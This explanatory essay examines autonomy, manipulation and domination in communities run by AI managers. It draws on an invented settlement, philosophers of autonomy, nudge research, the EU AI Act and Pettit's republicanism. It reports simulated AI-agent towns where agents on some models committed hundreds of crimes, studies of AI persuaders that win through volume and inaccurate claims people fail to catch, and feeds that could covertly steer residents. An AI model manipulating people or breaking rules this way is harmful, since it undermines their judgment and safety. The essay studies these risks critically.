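# Human agency and self-organisation in communities managed by AI

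## What it means for an AI system to manage a community

A managed environment is a social setting in which a system outside the members' direct control sets their options, rules, rewards, introductions or information in pursuit of an objective. The manager is the AI system that runs the setting, and the objective is the quantity its builders want it to increase, such as total earnings, cooperation between members or time spent on a platform. A workplace, a housing scheme, an online forum or a dating service may be a managed environment. Political philosophers, sociologists of work, economists and computer scientists have all written about such settings, and a common question in their work is whether people who live or work under a manager can still govern themselves, form real bonds and act on their own judgment.

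The AI manager is distinct from its owner, the firm, trust or public body that chooses its objective, pays for it and can switch it off. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that relations between people and bots can so far be reduced to relations between people, because somebody steers the company or deployed the bot. He allows that generative AI may change this. As long as the reduction holds, a complaint about the manager is also a complaint about whoever set its objective.

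### Five powers

One way to manage a community is to allocate its resources. In June 2026, an optimiser split $10,000 of community money among residents' proposals at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long pop-up village in northern California, according to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*.

An AI system that manages a community can set and enforce rules. According to a study summarised in *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021), the Uber app makes it almost impossible in practice for drivers not to comply, because it measures what they do and they risk exclusion from the platform.

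An AI system can arrange who meets whom, as Tinder does when it matches users, and it can filter information, as the recommender systems of Facebook or TikTok do when they select what each user sees. It can also represent people. In the Californian village, AI personas judged the funding proposals on behalf of their principals, the people they represented.

Someone who dislikes the matches on a dating app can close the app and keep their job, their home and their news. But if one manager holds several of these powers over the same people, those who refuse it in one area may lose something in another. Lazar adds that systems of this kind carry the communication that social relations consist of, so they partly make up those relations and can monitor and alter them in real time.

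### Algorithmic governance

Algorithmic governance means steering people's conduct by automatically collecting data and automatically setting or enforcing rules. One of the first accounts of it came from research on office work. In 1999 and 2000, the sociologist A. Aneesh conducted 50 formal interviews and about as many informal ones with programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the United States and India. In *Technologically Coded Authority*, Aneesh (2002) argued that control had moved into software, and he called the result "algocracy", the rule of the algorithm. Many observers at the time thought instead that workers were gaining freedom because firms had fewer middle managers.

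Aneesh contrasts algocracy with two older ways of running an organisation. Bureaucracy works through offices and written rules. Panoptic control, named after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, works through surveillance. Inmates can never tell whether they are being watched, so they behave as if they always are. Algocracy works through code. Aneesh gives the example of a bank teller who fills in a form on a screen and cannot put the address where the phone number goes. Nobody orders the teller to comply or punishes a lapse, because the software leaves no other way to do the job.

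Aneesh concluded from this that code depends much less than bureaucracy on people accepting its authority, because they have no alternative to compare it with. In Max Weber's classic account of bureaucracy, officials depend on people accepting the authority of impersonal rules. The difference matters to a community because members have no way to defy a rule when a form rejects the wrong entry. Where members can break a rule, those in charge can learn from how often they do, and open defiance may start a campaign for change.

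Aneesh's later article, *Global Labor* (2009), compared algocracy with bureaucracy and the market instead. The term has since spread beyond offices. A talk published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) applies it to any use of big data, machine learning or robotics in systems of governance.

The teller's form is a fixed template, but a modern management system adjusts itself as it operates. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation*, describes such systems, which continually collect data from the setting they regulate and use it to refine their own operation towards a goal fixed in advance. She divides the process into three components, which a household thermostat also has: it holds a target temperature, reads the current one and turns the heating on or off.

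- **Setting a standard.** The standard may stay fixed or adapt as data comes in.
- **Gathering information.** The system may work from records of what people did or from predictions of what they will do.
- **Changing behaviour.** The system may carry out its decision automatically or only recommend a course.

Each of the three stages has two possibilities, which gives eight forms. A speed camera that issues its own fines combines a fixed standard, a record of past conduct and automatic execution. A feed that promotes whatever a user will probably click on differs from the camera at all three stages.

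Real systems can be hard to classify. Ulbricht and Yeung report two difficulties that Bellanova and de Goede found in security programmes which screen air passengers and bank transfers. The aim of "security" was often vague and shifted over time, so no one had fixed the goal in advance. The programmes also flagged people for closer scrutiny by an officer, which is more than a recommendation and less than a sanction. The vague goal is the more serious difficulty for communities, because "wellbeing" is at least as vague as "security". Before a manager can increase wellbeing, somebody has to choose a measurable quantity to stand in for it, and much of the later dispute about the manager's conduct is about the choice of that quantity.

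The difference between recommending and executing also matters in practice, because a recommendation leaves people room to use their own judgment. How many do so is an empirical question. Ulbricht and Yeung cite a study by Festic in which users did not follow algorithmic recommendations blindly, and some had developed ways of coping with the risks they saw. However, few users saw the risks.

None of this makes algorithmic governance wrong in itself. Lazar argues against simply eliminating such power and requires that it serve justifiable ends, follow legitimate procedures, and be exercised by those with the authority to do so. A manager could serve justifiable ends and still fail the other two requirements.

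### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the capacity to act on one's intentions and affect what happens. Autonomy is the capacity to form, examine and revise the judgments and wants one acts on. A tool that improves one can damage the other, although the two words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech.

Delegated voting can increase a person's agency while reducing her part in deliberation. Suppose a woman with a full-time job has a vote on 35 proposals for spending a common fund. She reads six, argues about two of them over dinner, changes her mind about one, and votes on all six. The next year, an AI delegate that knows her tastes votes on all 35, much as she would have. Her agency has grown, because more of the money goes where she would like. But she hasn't read or argued about any of the proposals, so she keeps a view she would have revised over dinner.

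Cosmos Institute, which helped to run the experiment in the Californian village, worries that people whose personas vote for them, as happened there, can gain representation while hearing fewer opposing arguments and revising fewer views. The Institute presents this as a possibility and reports no measurement of the loss. The loss depends on whether the delegated task is one through which people come to know what they think. Participants in the village also asked their agents where dinner was, which probably did not weaken anyone's judgment.

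Genuine agency means acting effectively on judgments that are one's own, so it requires autonomy as well as agency. For a group, the counterpart of autonomy is self-determination, which is control over its own rules and aims.

### Planned order and self-organised order

The economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished two kinds of social order. A taxis is an order that someone designs for a purpose, such as an army or a firm. A cosmos, such as a language or a market, grows out of the actions of many people who adjust to one another without anyone planning the whole. In self-organisation, members make and change their own groups, norms and rules without a central plan. This is closer to a cosmos than a taxis, but it involves more intention than the word "self-organisation" may suggest. Neighbours who found a choir do so deliberately, even though the choir doesn't have to fit into a master plan.

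This contrast has already guided the design of a system. The organisers of the Californian village could have installed one central AI, but they gave each participant a separate agent. Cosmos Institute explains that they hoped forms of cooperation would emerge that the designers could not foresee.

An AI manager blurs the distinction between planned and self-organised communities. If it only suggests introductions, nobody plans the friendships that follow and people form them freely, but the manager has picked every pair. The resulting network is neither clearly self-organised nor entirely planned. Hayek accepted that a spontaneous order may rest on rules that someone made deliberately, so the presence of a designer does not settle whether a community is self-organised.

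*Self-Governing Systems* (Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, 2025) defines self-governance as covering both operational and constitutional decisions about how a group selects, modifies, applies and enforces its social arrangements. On a natural reading, an operational decision applies a rule to a particular case, while a constitutional one settles what the rules are and who may change them. A community could hand a manager nearly all its operational decisions and still determine itself, provided that it kept the constitutional ones and was able to use them. This condition is demanding, because people who cannot organise are badly placed to change any rule. On Ulbricht and Yeung's account, the Uber app leaves drivers so little discretion that it hinders trust and self-organisation among them.

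### An invented settlement

The following case is invented. It is evidence of nothing, but it keeps the details fixed while the arguments about them change.

A settlement of 160 adults stands on land owned by a non-profit trust, an hour by road from the nearest city. Each adult pays $250 a month into a common fund, for a monthly total of $40,000. The settlement has no elected council. An AI manager makes the decisions in the table, and the trust steps in only if the system breaks down.

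| Task | What the manager does | What a resident can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Divides the money each month among repairs, shared meals and projects that residents propose | Nothing: residents may propose projects but cannot withhold payment or block a decision |
| Housing | Reassigns homes once a year | One move in any three years |
| Chores | Assigns each adult about five hours a week | Any task for which the resident finds a substitute; otherwise a missed shift costs $20 |
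| Introductions | Suggests two people a week whom the resident might like to meet | Every suggestion, at no cost |
| Notice feed | Decides the order in which notices appear on the settlement's app | Nothing: residents can search for any notice but cannot change the order |

The manager's objective is the average satisfaction of current residents, who each rate their life in the settlement from 0 to 10 every month. The trust chose this objective and also requires the manager to keep the fund out of debt. Residents may write to the trust about the objective but cannot change it. The trust means well, and the manager works as its builders intended.

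Anyone may leave on two months' notice, but they forfeit the $3,000 joining fee and give up their home, which belongs to the trust. Many would also have to find a new school for their children, and most would move away from most of their friends.

In Yeung's terms, the average rating is the standard. The information consists of the ratings, the chore records, which notices people open and which introductions lead to a second meeting. To change behaviour, the manager carries out its own decisions on housing and money, but it only recommends introductions. It has only four of the five powers, because it does not represent anyone and residents have no AI delegates.

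The average is an awkward objective because it rises when the roofs stop leaking, but also when people come to expect less or when an unhappy resident moves out and is no longer counted. The manager can drift towards the last two outcomes even if nobody at the trust wanted them.

### Towns without people

The AI-run towns reported in the news in 2026 had no human inhabitants, though a reader might mistake them for human communities managed by AI. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) describes the towns, which the start-up Emergence AI ran under different AI models. According to a Polish report, *Zrobili miasteczko dla botów. Jeden zapomniał, żeby przeżyć* (Spider's Web, 2026), each town had ten AI agents.

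Emergence AI's own description of the project, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, presents it as a way to study how autonomous agents behave over long periods. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents it as a platform for evaluating agents. Five worlds with the same roles and starting conditions ran for up to 15 days, four on a single model each and the fifth on a mixture. Spider's Web reports that the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes, those on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683, and those on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 in four days, after which no Grok agents survived. It also reports that the GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes but neglected their own survival and died out as well.

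These results show how models behave and do not show how people behave under a manager. Even as a comparison of models they are weak evidence, since each model had only one world. An agent in such a town has no child at the local school and no $3,000 to forfeit. Researchers would need to test against actual people whether models trained on human writing reproduce human habits well enough to stand in for residents. The five towns give little reason to assume that they do, because the outcomes ranged from unbroken order to extinction under the same rules, and so cannot all resemble what a human town would have done. Evidence about people has to come from settings with people in them, such as experiments in which an AI planner sets the terms for groups of human players, or the records of platform work.

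The simulations are relevant to the narrower question of how AI agents vote. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and agreed 98 percent of the time. A community planning to give every member a delegate built on the same model would want to know whether such agreement reflected the members' views or came from the model.

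## When a choice made in a designed setting is a person's own

Even when people vote and choose without AI delegates, their choices may not be fully their own if whoever designed their surroundings also influenced what they want.

Suppose Nora, a resident of the invented settlement, moved there three years ago hoping to start a pottery workshop. She applied to the common fund three times, and each time the manager spent the money on something else. After that she stopped opening notices about crafts. The feed moved them down and showed her more about the shared meals, which she did open. Today she cooks for her neighbours twice a week, and nobody lied to her or forced her to do it. She rates her life at 9 out of 10 and says she has no interest in pottery.

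Philosophers would disagree about whether Nora's wish to cook is her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual conditions of autonomy into competency, which covers capacities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which concerns whether the wants a person acts on are her own. Nora plainly has the capacities. A person can also lack autonomy in one respect but have it in general, like a smoker who cannot quit. So even if Nora's wish to cook were not her own, it would not follow that other people may run her life.

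### Endorsement on reflection

Harry Frankfurt's account of free will, first published in 1971, starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to be moved by the craving. For Frankfurt, a person wills freely when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by, and he later added that she must endorse it wholeheartedly. Nora meets both conditions. She is glad to be someone who feeds her neighbours and would be sorry to lose the desire to do it.

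Frankfurt's account also counts as autonomous some people who seem to have no will of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses the Deferential Wife, a character invented by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career and, when she forms interests of her own, counts them as less important than his. Andrea Westlund points out that this woman seems entirely unambivalent, so on Frankfurt's account her deference is autonomous. A desire implanted by a hypnotist would also be autonomous on this account if the hypnotist implanted approval of it too. If manipulation can produce a desire, it can also produce the second desire that endorses it, and checking the second would require a third, which starts an infinite regress.

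Gerald Dworkin added a condition to exclude such cases. In his view, as Vice (1999) describes it in *Personal Autonomy*, a person must identify with her wants after critical reflection, and nothing may have influenced her in ways that make the process of identification alien to her. Dworkin calls the second requirement procedural independence. Vice argues that a person can meet both conditions and still not be autonomous. Nora meets the first, but the second is harder to apply, because it is unclear whether sorting someone's notices for three years counts as an alien influence on her thinking.

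An experiment at Lund University gives another reason to be cautious about endorsement. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* describes how participants chose the face they found most attractive, and the researchers then handed them a different one. Most didn't notice and explained why they had picked it. If people can sincerely justify a choice they never made, Nora's explanation of why she loves cooking is weak evidence about where that love came from.

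### How the want arose

John Christman proposed in 1991 to look at a desire's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions. In paraphrase, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when attending to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not come about (or would not have) under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
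3. the self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman later put the point in terms of alienation. For him, a desire is authentic if the person would neither judge it negatively nor recoil from it after reflecting critically on how she came to have it.

The trust could carry out this test in the settlement because the manager keeps records. It could show Nora her three applications, the dates when craft notices moved down her feed, and the rise in her ratings that followed. Her wish to cook would count as her own if she didn't mind what she saw, but not if she felt cheated.

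But it may prove little that a person doesn't object to how they came to want something. Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well, has many friends and spends a great deal of time and money on her appearance, because she has absorbed the idea that looks determine worth. Benson objects that such norms run too deep for her to have resisted them, even if she had watched herself acquire them. A capable manager might likewise instil both a want and a lack of objection to how it was acquired. Christman's second condition is meant to exclude this, but applying it requires already knowing which influences inhibit reflection.

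Nora also resembles the fox in Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have because better options were closed to them. The fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that he does not want them. Elster describes this change as an unconscious process, distinct from learning, that spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what he cannot have. Nora may have tried cooking and learned that she liked it more than pottery, or she may have dropped pottery because three refusals hurt. Her rating of 9 is consistent with both explanations. Funding a kiln and watching whether her interest returned would help show which is right, but a manager built to raise average satisfaction has little reason to run an experiment that might unsettle a contented resident.

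Some philosophers accept that an adaptive preference can be autonomous. Marilyn Friedman gives the example of a woman who stays in an abusive marriage because of religious or moral norms. Friedman argues that if the woman really cares about those norms, her preference passes a threshold of autonomy, although she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. Friedman concedes that choices made under such pressure are less reliable signs of what a person cares about. Nora, who has lost only a workshop, would pass this threshold if she now cares about cooking.

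### Social standing and real alternatives

On relational accounts, a person's autonomy depends on her relationships and circumstances as well as her psychology. Some relational theorists treat relationships and circumstances only as causes that help or hinder reflection, but Marina Oshana makes them part of the definition of autonomy. On her definition, an autonomous person must have "de facto power and authority" over the choices that matter to the direction of her life. Nora has little such power under the settlement's rules, and she could escape them only by giving up her home and the daily company of her friends. Oshana would probably deny that Nora is autonomous, however happy Nora is. This verdict is close to the charge of domination, which concerns unaccountable power whether or not anyone uses it.

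That strictness risks treating people who accept restrictions as dupes. Uma Narayan refuses to see the Sufi Pirzadi that way. They are a community of women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that the practice restricts their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but they also value it as a mark of propriety and standing. Narayan holds that a normal adult's choice is autonomous unless she has a serious impairment or somebody literally coerces her.

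Relational theorists also disagree with one another. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* examines how Oshana and Westlund reached conflicting conclusions about the "Taliban woman", an example of someone who accepts a life of extreme dependence out of piety. For Westlund, a woman can be autonomously committed to norms that subordinate her as long as she is answerable to others for that commitment. Serene Khader, in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), argues that building social conditions into the definition of autonomy leads to perverse conclusions, including when autonomy serves to limit paternalism. Nora's case suggests how this could happen, because if life under a manager makes her non-autonomous by definition, her statement that she wants to stay carries less weight against anyone who proposes to rescue her.

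Joseph Raz combines the inner and outer conditions. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises his requirements for autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, uses Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit to show why options matter. Nobody tricked or pushed the man, and his mind works, but he has only trivial things to choose between. To show that the problem is not just his misery, Wall also imagines someone with no significant options who happens to get exactly the life she wants. She still lacks control, because nothing would have changed had she decided differently. To illustrate the need for independence, he imagines a person who reasons excellently but whose choices are steered by a manipulator.

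On Raz's account, Nora has the abilities autonomy requires, so whether she is autonomous depends on the other two conditions, her options and her independence. Her days are full of options, but Wall denies that more options always mean more autonomy, since an enticing one can draw a person away from plans she would rather keep. A feed full of appealing suppers might give Nora more to do this week and make the workshop less likely. Her independence depends on whether the feed manipulates her.

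Nora joined freely and agreed to the rules, which justifies some limits on her later choices but does not settle whether these limits are too severe. Wall distinguishes a life that someone once chose autonomously from one in which she goes on making her own decisions, and argues that only the second captures what autonomy contributes to well-being. People may still bind themselves, as they do in marriage, provided that enough options remain afterwards.

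### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can skip the details of Nora's case and argue from general premises:

1. The manager shaped the residents' wants.
2. Wants that someone else has shaped are not one's own.
3. A choice is one's own only if the wants behind it are one's own.
4. Therefore the residents' choices are not their own.

The first premise is plainly true of the community in *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. About a thousand people live there under a small board of planners, and the community trains its children's habits and emotions from infancy. In one exercise, a young child receives a lollipop dusted with sugar so that a single lick will show. The child may eat it later in the day only if it is untouched. The founder, Frazier, tells visitors that members nearly always do what they want, and that the designers make sure they want what is best for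 themselves and the community.

Frazier's members endorse their wants, so they pass Frankfurt's test. They may also pass Christman's, since Frazier is open about the training and they do not mind it, although the training also produced that attitude. They fail Oshana's because the planners hold the power. The settlement's manager has done much less than Skinner's planners. Nora already had a character when she arrived as an adult, and the manager affected only which of her interests she pursued. The first premise is therefore only partly true of the settlement.

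Upbringing is the obvious objection to the second premise. Every adult's wants began with parents, teachers and friends she did not choose, so if a want shaped by others were not a person's own, nobody would have wants of their own. The philosopher Annette Baier calls persons the heirs of those who formed and cared for them, and Cavalli quotes Cornelius Castoriadis dismissing autonomy free of all external influence as "a philosophical fantasy".

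Some philosophers accept that conclusion, or something near it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), incompatibilists hold that people do not govern themselves if causes outside their control fully determine their motives. For them, mind control is only a conspicuous example of a condition that would hold everywhere if determinism were true. The position is consistent, but it leaves no special complaint against the manager, because people in an ordinary village would not govern themselves either.

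The complaint holds only if a manager differs from a parent in some relevant way. Robert Kane points to concealment. He calls the control practised in *Walden Two* covert and non-constraining, because the controllers get people to want what the controllers want, and the people meet no obstacle that would alert them. Secrecy takes away the chance to object, but openness alone does not restore it, since explaining the purpose of the lollipop to a three-year-old would not enable her to assess that purpose.

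In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele imagines Ann, a hard-working philosopher who has formed and examined her values over many years, and Beth, who is equally gifted but cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values with copies of Ann's. Both women now endorse their values on reflection, but Mele counts only Ann as autonomous, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacities for judging and controlling what she values. This is a difficult case for theories that judge autonomy only by a person's present state of mind. Parents also bypass a child's reasoning when they instil values, but a decent upbringing develops the child's capacity to question those values too.

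Whether the person can undo the shaping also matters. Beth cannot shed her implanted values, but this alone does not make them foreign, since most parents could not shed their love for their children either. Still, when a person has acquired a want with little reasoning of her own, being able to examine and drop it lets her decide afterwards whether to keep it.

These replies work best together, and reversibility is probably the most useful in a managed environment. Checking whether a filter bypassed someone's reasoning is a poor way to judge its effects, because a filter leaves reasoning intact and supplies it with true but selected material. Nora knows that the feed sorts her notices, though not how, and she can reason well from what it shows her. She can also search for craft notices, and visiting a potter in the city might revive her interest. She therefore has a better claim to her wish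 to cook than Beth has to her industriousness, and her claim would be stronger still if she could switch the sorting off.

### Nudges that learn

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that it makes no sense to object to choice design as such, because some design is unavoidable. A school cafeteria must put some food at the front, and children take more of what they reach first. Notices likewise have to appear in some order. A nudge, in their sense, predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives, and people can avoid it easily and cheaply.

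Some influence is unavoidable, but that does not make any particular aim unavoidable. The settlement could list notices by date or let residents set the order. Either would affect what people read, but neither would involve choosing notices for their effect on the monthly ratings.

A cafeteria counter also stays the same for everyone until somebody rearranges it. In 2017, Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that a system keeps re-personalising from data. The system adjusts the choices it presents as the individual's behaviour changes, sends the data back to the designer for other uses, and refines the design as trends appear across the whole population. Wang and Pea (2024), in *Algorithmic Autonomy in Data-Driven AI*, note that platforms infer people's economic situation, health and preferences from such data. Shoppers who dislike a supermarket's layout can compare notes and complain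 together because they all see the same layout. This is harder for Nora and her neighbour, whose feeds differ and will both have changed by next week.

Personalisation can influence people without manipulating them. *Online Manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. A manipulated person does not recognise that the reasons she acts on are somebody else's. By this definition, a feed that shows Nora meals because she likes cooking does not manipulate her, but a feed would if it detected when she felt lonely and chose those evenings to hide notices about flats in the city.

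The emphasis on hiddenness can be disputed, since a friend who openly plays on someone's guilt is arguably manipulating her too. Another difficulty is that the manager may have found the lonely evenings by trial and error, without anyone deciding to exploit them. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that AI systems are not moral agents and cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. There are still norms about how such systems ought to be, and the people responsible, such as designers and users, have the corresponding duties. The trust therefore could not excuse the hidden notices by saying that nobody had planned them.

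Experiments on defaults, the options that apply unless people change them, suggest that disclosing an influence solves less of the problem than one might expect, so hiddenness is probably only part of it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical care they would want if too ill to say, with one answer set as the default. Some participants learned about the default beforehand, and others learned afterwards and could revise their answers. The default still influenced decisions in both cases. Bruns and colleagues (2018) found something similar in a laboratory experiment on contributions to climate protection, where explaining a default's influence or purpose did not significantly weaken its effect.

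Defaults do not seem to depend on deceit, which counts against calling them all manipulative. But a notice saying "this option is preselected" gives people little protection if the option is bad for them. The persistence of the effect does not show whether participants read the notice and accepted the default as advice or simply took the easy route.

### When an AI system argues

A manager that can hold a conversation can also influence residents by arguing with them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants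 which kind of partner they had, and they measured the effects against a chat with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion and how much further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
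| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. (AI's lead over the coached group comes from a comparison within that experiment.)

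The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, as the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

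In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of this persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their attitudes, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision.

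An argument made of factual claims appeals to a person's reasoning, unlike what the brainwashers did to Beth. Still, people reason badly when claims arrive faster than they can check them. The decay suggests that people largely recover from a single conversation. But a manager could talk to the same residents every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition sustains or compounds the effect. They also caution that their human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the AI's lead may not extend to people the audience knows and trusts. In a settlement of 160 adults, residents would often have such people to turn to. Telling residents they were talking to a machine might not help much, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that messages with an AI label were no less persuasive.

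### What European law forbids

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited one class of influence outright. Nobody may place on the market, put into service or use an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The objective or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
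- The distortion causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- It does so in a manner that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group of persons.

An effect is enough to meet the second condition, so a provider cannot defend itself by showing that it did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's recitals add that the significant harm need not be intended either. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

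Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an influence only if it meets all four conditions, although consumer or data protection law may still forbid an influence that does not. The article does not prohibit open defaults, accurate arguments or a feed that sorts notices by interest. According to the recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Even a deliberately deceptive technique that changes someone's decision falls outside the article if it is not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation has no such threshold, because they think covert influence wrongs a person by taking over her decision, whether or not she ends up worse off.

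If the settlement were in the European Union, Nora would have no case under this provision, because sorting notices by what she opens is neither subliminal nor purposefully deceptive, and giving up pottery is not a significant harm. But if the manager deceived a seriously ill resident into staying an hour from the nearest hospital, all four conditions could well be met.

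## Freedom under a benevolent manager

Nobody broke European law by sorting Nora's notices, and perhaps nobody manipulated her, but some political philosophers would still call her unfree. They object to the power that the manager and the trust have over her, whatever either does with it. Philip Pettit gave this view its best-known modern form in *Republicanism* (1997). The title refers to a tradition that goes back to the Roman republic.

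### The slave of a kindly master

Pettit asks readers to imagine a slave whose master is kind. The master lets him choose his work, his friends and his hours, and never strikes or threatens him. Some philosophers understand freedom as non-interference, the absence of obstacles imposed by other people. On that view, the slave is free as long as his master stays kind. Isaiah Berlin, who defended a version of this view in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", accepted that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a good deal of liberty.

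Pettit thinks this gets the slave's case wrong. The slave does what he likes only because his master permits it, and the master could withdraw that permission at any time without answering to anyone. Pettit calls this domination. A person is dominated when they are subject to a power that can interfere in their life without answering to them, whether or not it does. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he finds the same condition in the marriage in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. The husband dotes on his wife (also called Nora) and denies her very little, but law and custom in the 1870s let him deny her almost anything.

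The two views lead to different conclusions about the settlement. Suppose that for a year the manager funds every project, moves nobody who would rather stay and charges nobody for a missed shift. Apart from the monthly payment, which residents accepted when they joined, nobody has interfered with them, so on the first view they have been free all year. On Pettit's view their position has not changed, because once a resident has used her one refusal in three years, the manager can still move her to another house and she cannot stop it.

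Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a subtler version of the view that freedom is non-interference, which counts the combinations of actions open to a person. If a slave keeps his free afternoons only by staying polite, he cannot both insult his master and have the afternoon off, so the master's power already makes him less free. The disagreement is then only about masters who would almost certainly never interfere. Pettit answers that if a lower risk of interference made a slave freer, he could make himself freer by flattering his master. Berlin denied that a prisoner becomes free by ceasing to want to leave, and Pettit thinks Berlin should also have denied that a slave can gain freedom by flattery.

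An AI manager has one advantage over a kindly master, which is that residents gain nothing by flattering it. But they may learn what it responds to. If low satisfaction ratings bring quicker repairs, a resident with a leaking roof has a reason to exaggerate her unhappiness.

### The case against the manager

Applied to the settlement, the republican argument runs as follows:

1. A person is unfree if someone else holds unanswerable power to interfere in her life.
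2. The manager or its owner holds such power over the residents.
3. Therefore the residents are unfree, however well they fare.

The trust fits the second premise well. It controls the manager, and residents can only write letters to it. Courts would enforce the residents' contracts and tenancy law might protect their homes, but within those limits the trust answers to no resident for how the fund is spent or who lives where.

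It is harder to say whether the manager itself can dominate anyone. Pettit holds that only an agent can, meaning a person or an organised body such as a firm or a state, so a landslide that ruins someone's plans does not dominate her. *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (2025) uses Dai's distinction between agency as the optimisation of outputs and agency as intrinsic purpose and normative judgment, and finds that current AI systems lack the second kind. If domination requires the second kind, the manager is an instrument through which the trust dominates the residents. The Conversation's *AI could make cities autonomous* supports this reading for whole cities, arguing that people put AI in charge of them by conscious political decisions.

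Pettit's own standard for agency is lower. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List treat anything as an agent if it represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts to change those surroundings to fit its goals. Firms meet this standard even though they have no feelings. List has since argued that AI systems can be agents in the same sense, and Lazar describes algorithms as functionally agential because they perceive changes and act on them.

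The dispute over whether a system without a will can dominate people matters little while the trust can switch the manager off, since the residents live under somebody's power either way. But suppose the trust dissolves and the system keeps running on servers paid for ten years ahead. If only beings with a will of their own can dominate, the residents have become freer, which is hard to believe when every rule is still in force and they have lost the only body they could complain to. Either a system without a will can dominate, or domination is only part of what is wrong with the residents' position and the rest is their lack of self-determination.

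### Power that serves people's interests

A defender of the manager could use Pettit's 1997 definition of domination against him. Power dominates only if it is arbitrary, and it is arbitrary if nothing forces whoever holds it to track the interests and ideas of the people affected. A kindly master's mood may change, but the manager has no moods and can only pursue the residents' satisfaction, so its code seems to bind it more tightly than any statute binds a minister.

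A satisfaction rating is a poor record of someone's interests, as Nora's 9 out of 10 suggests, and a manager that tries to raise the average rating may please 150 people at the expense of ten. Better measurement might fix both problems, but the trust could still replace the manager's objective next week. The code forces the manager to serve the residents only for as long as the trust wants it to, so the residents still depend on the trust's goodwill, as they would on a kindly master's.

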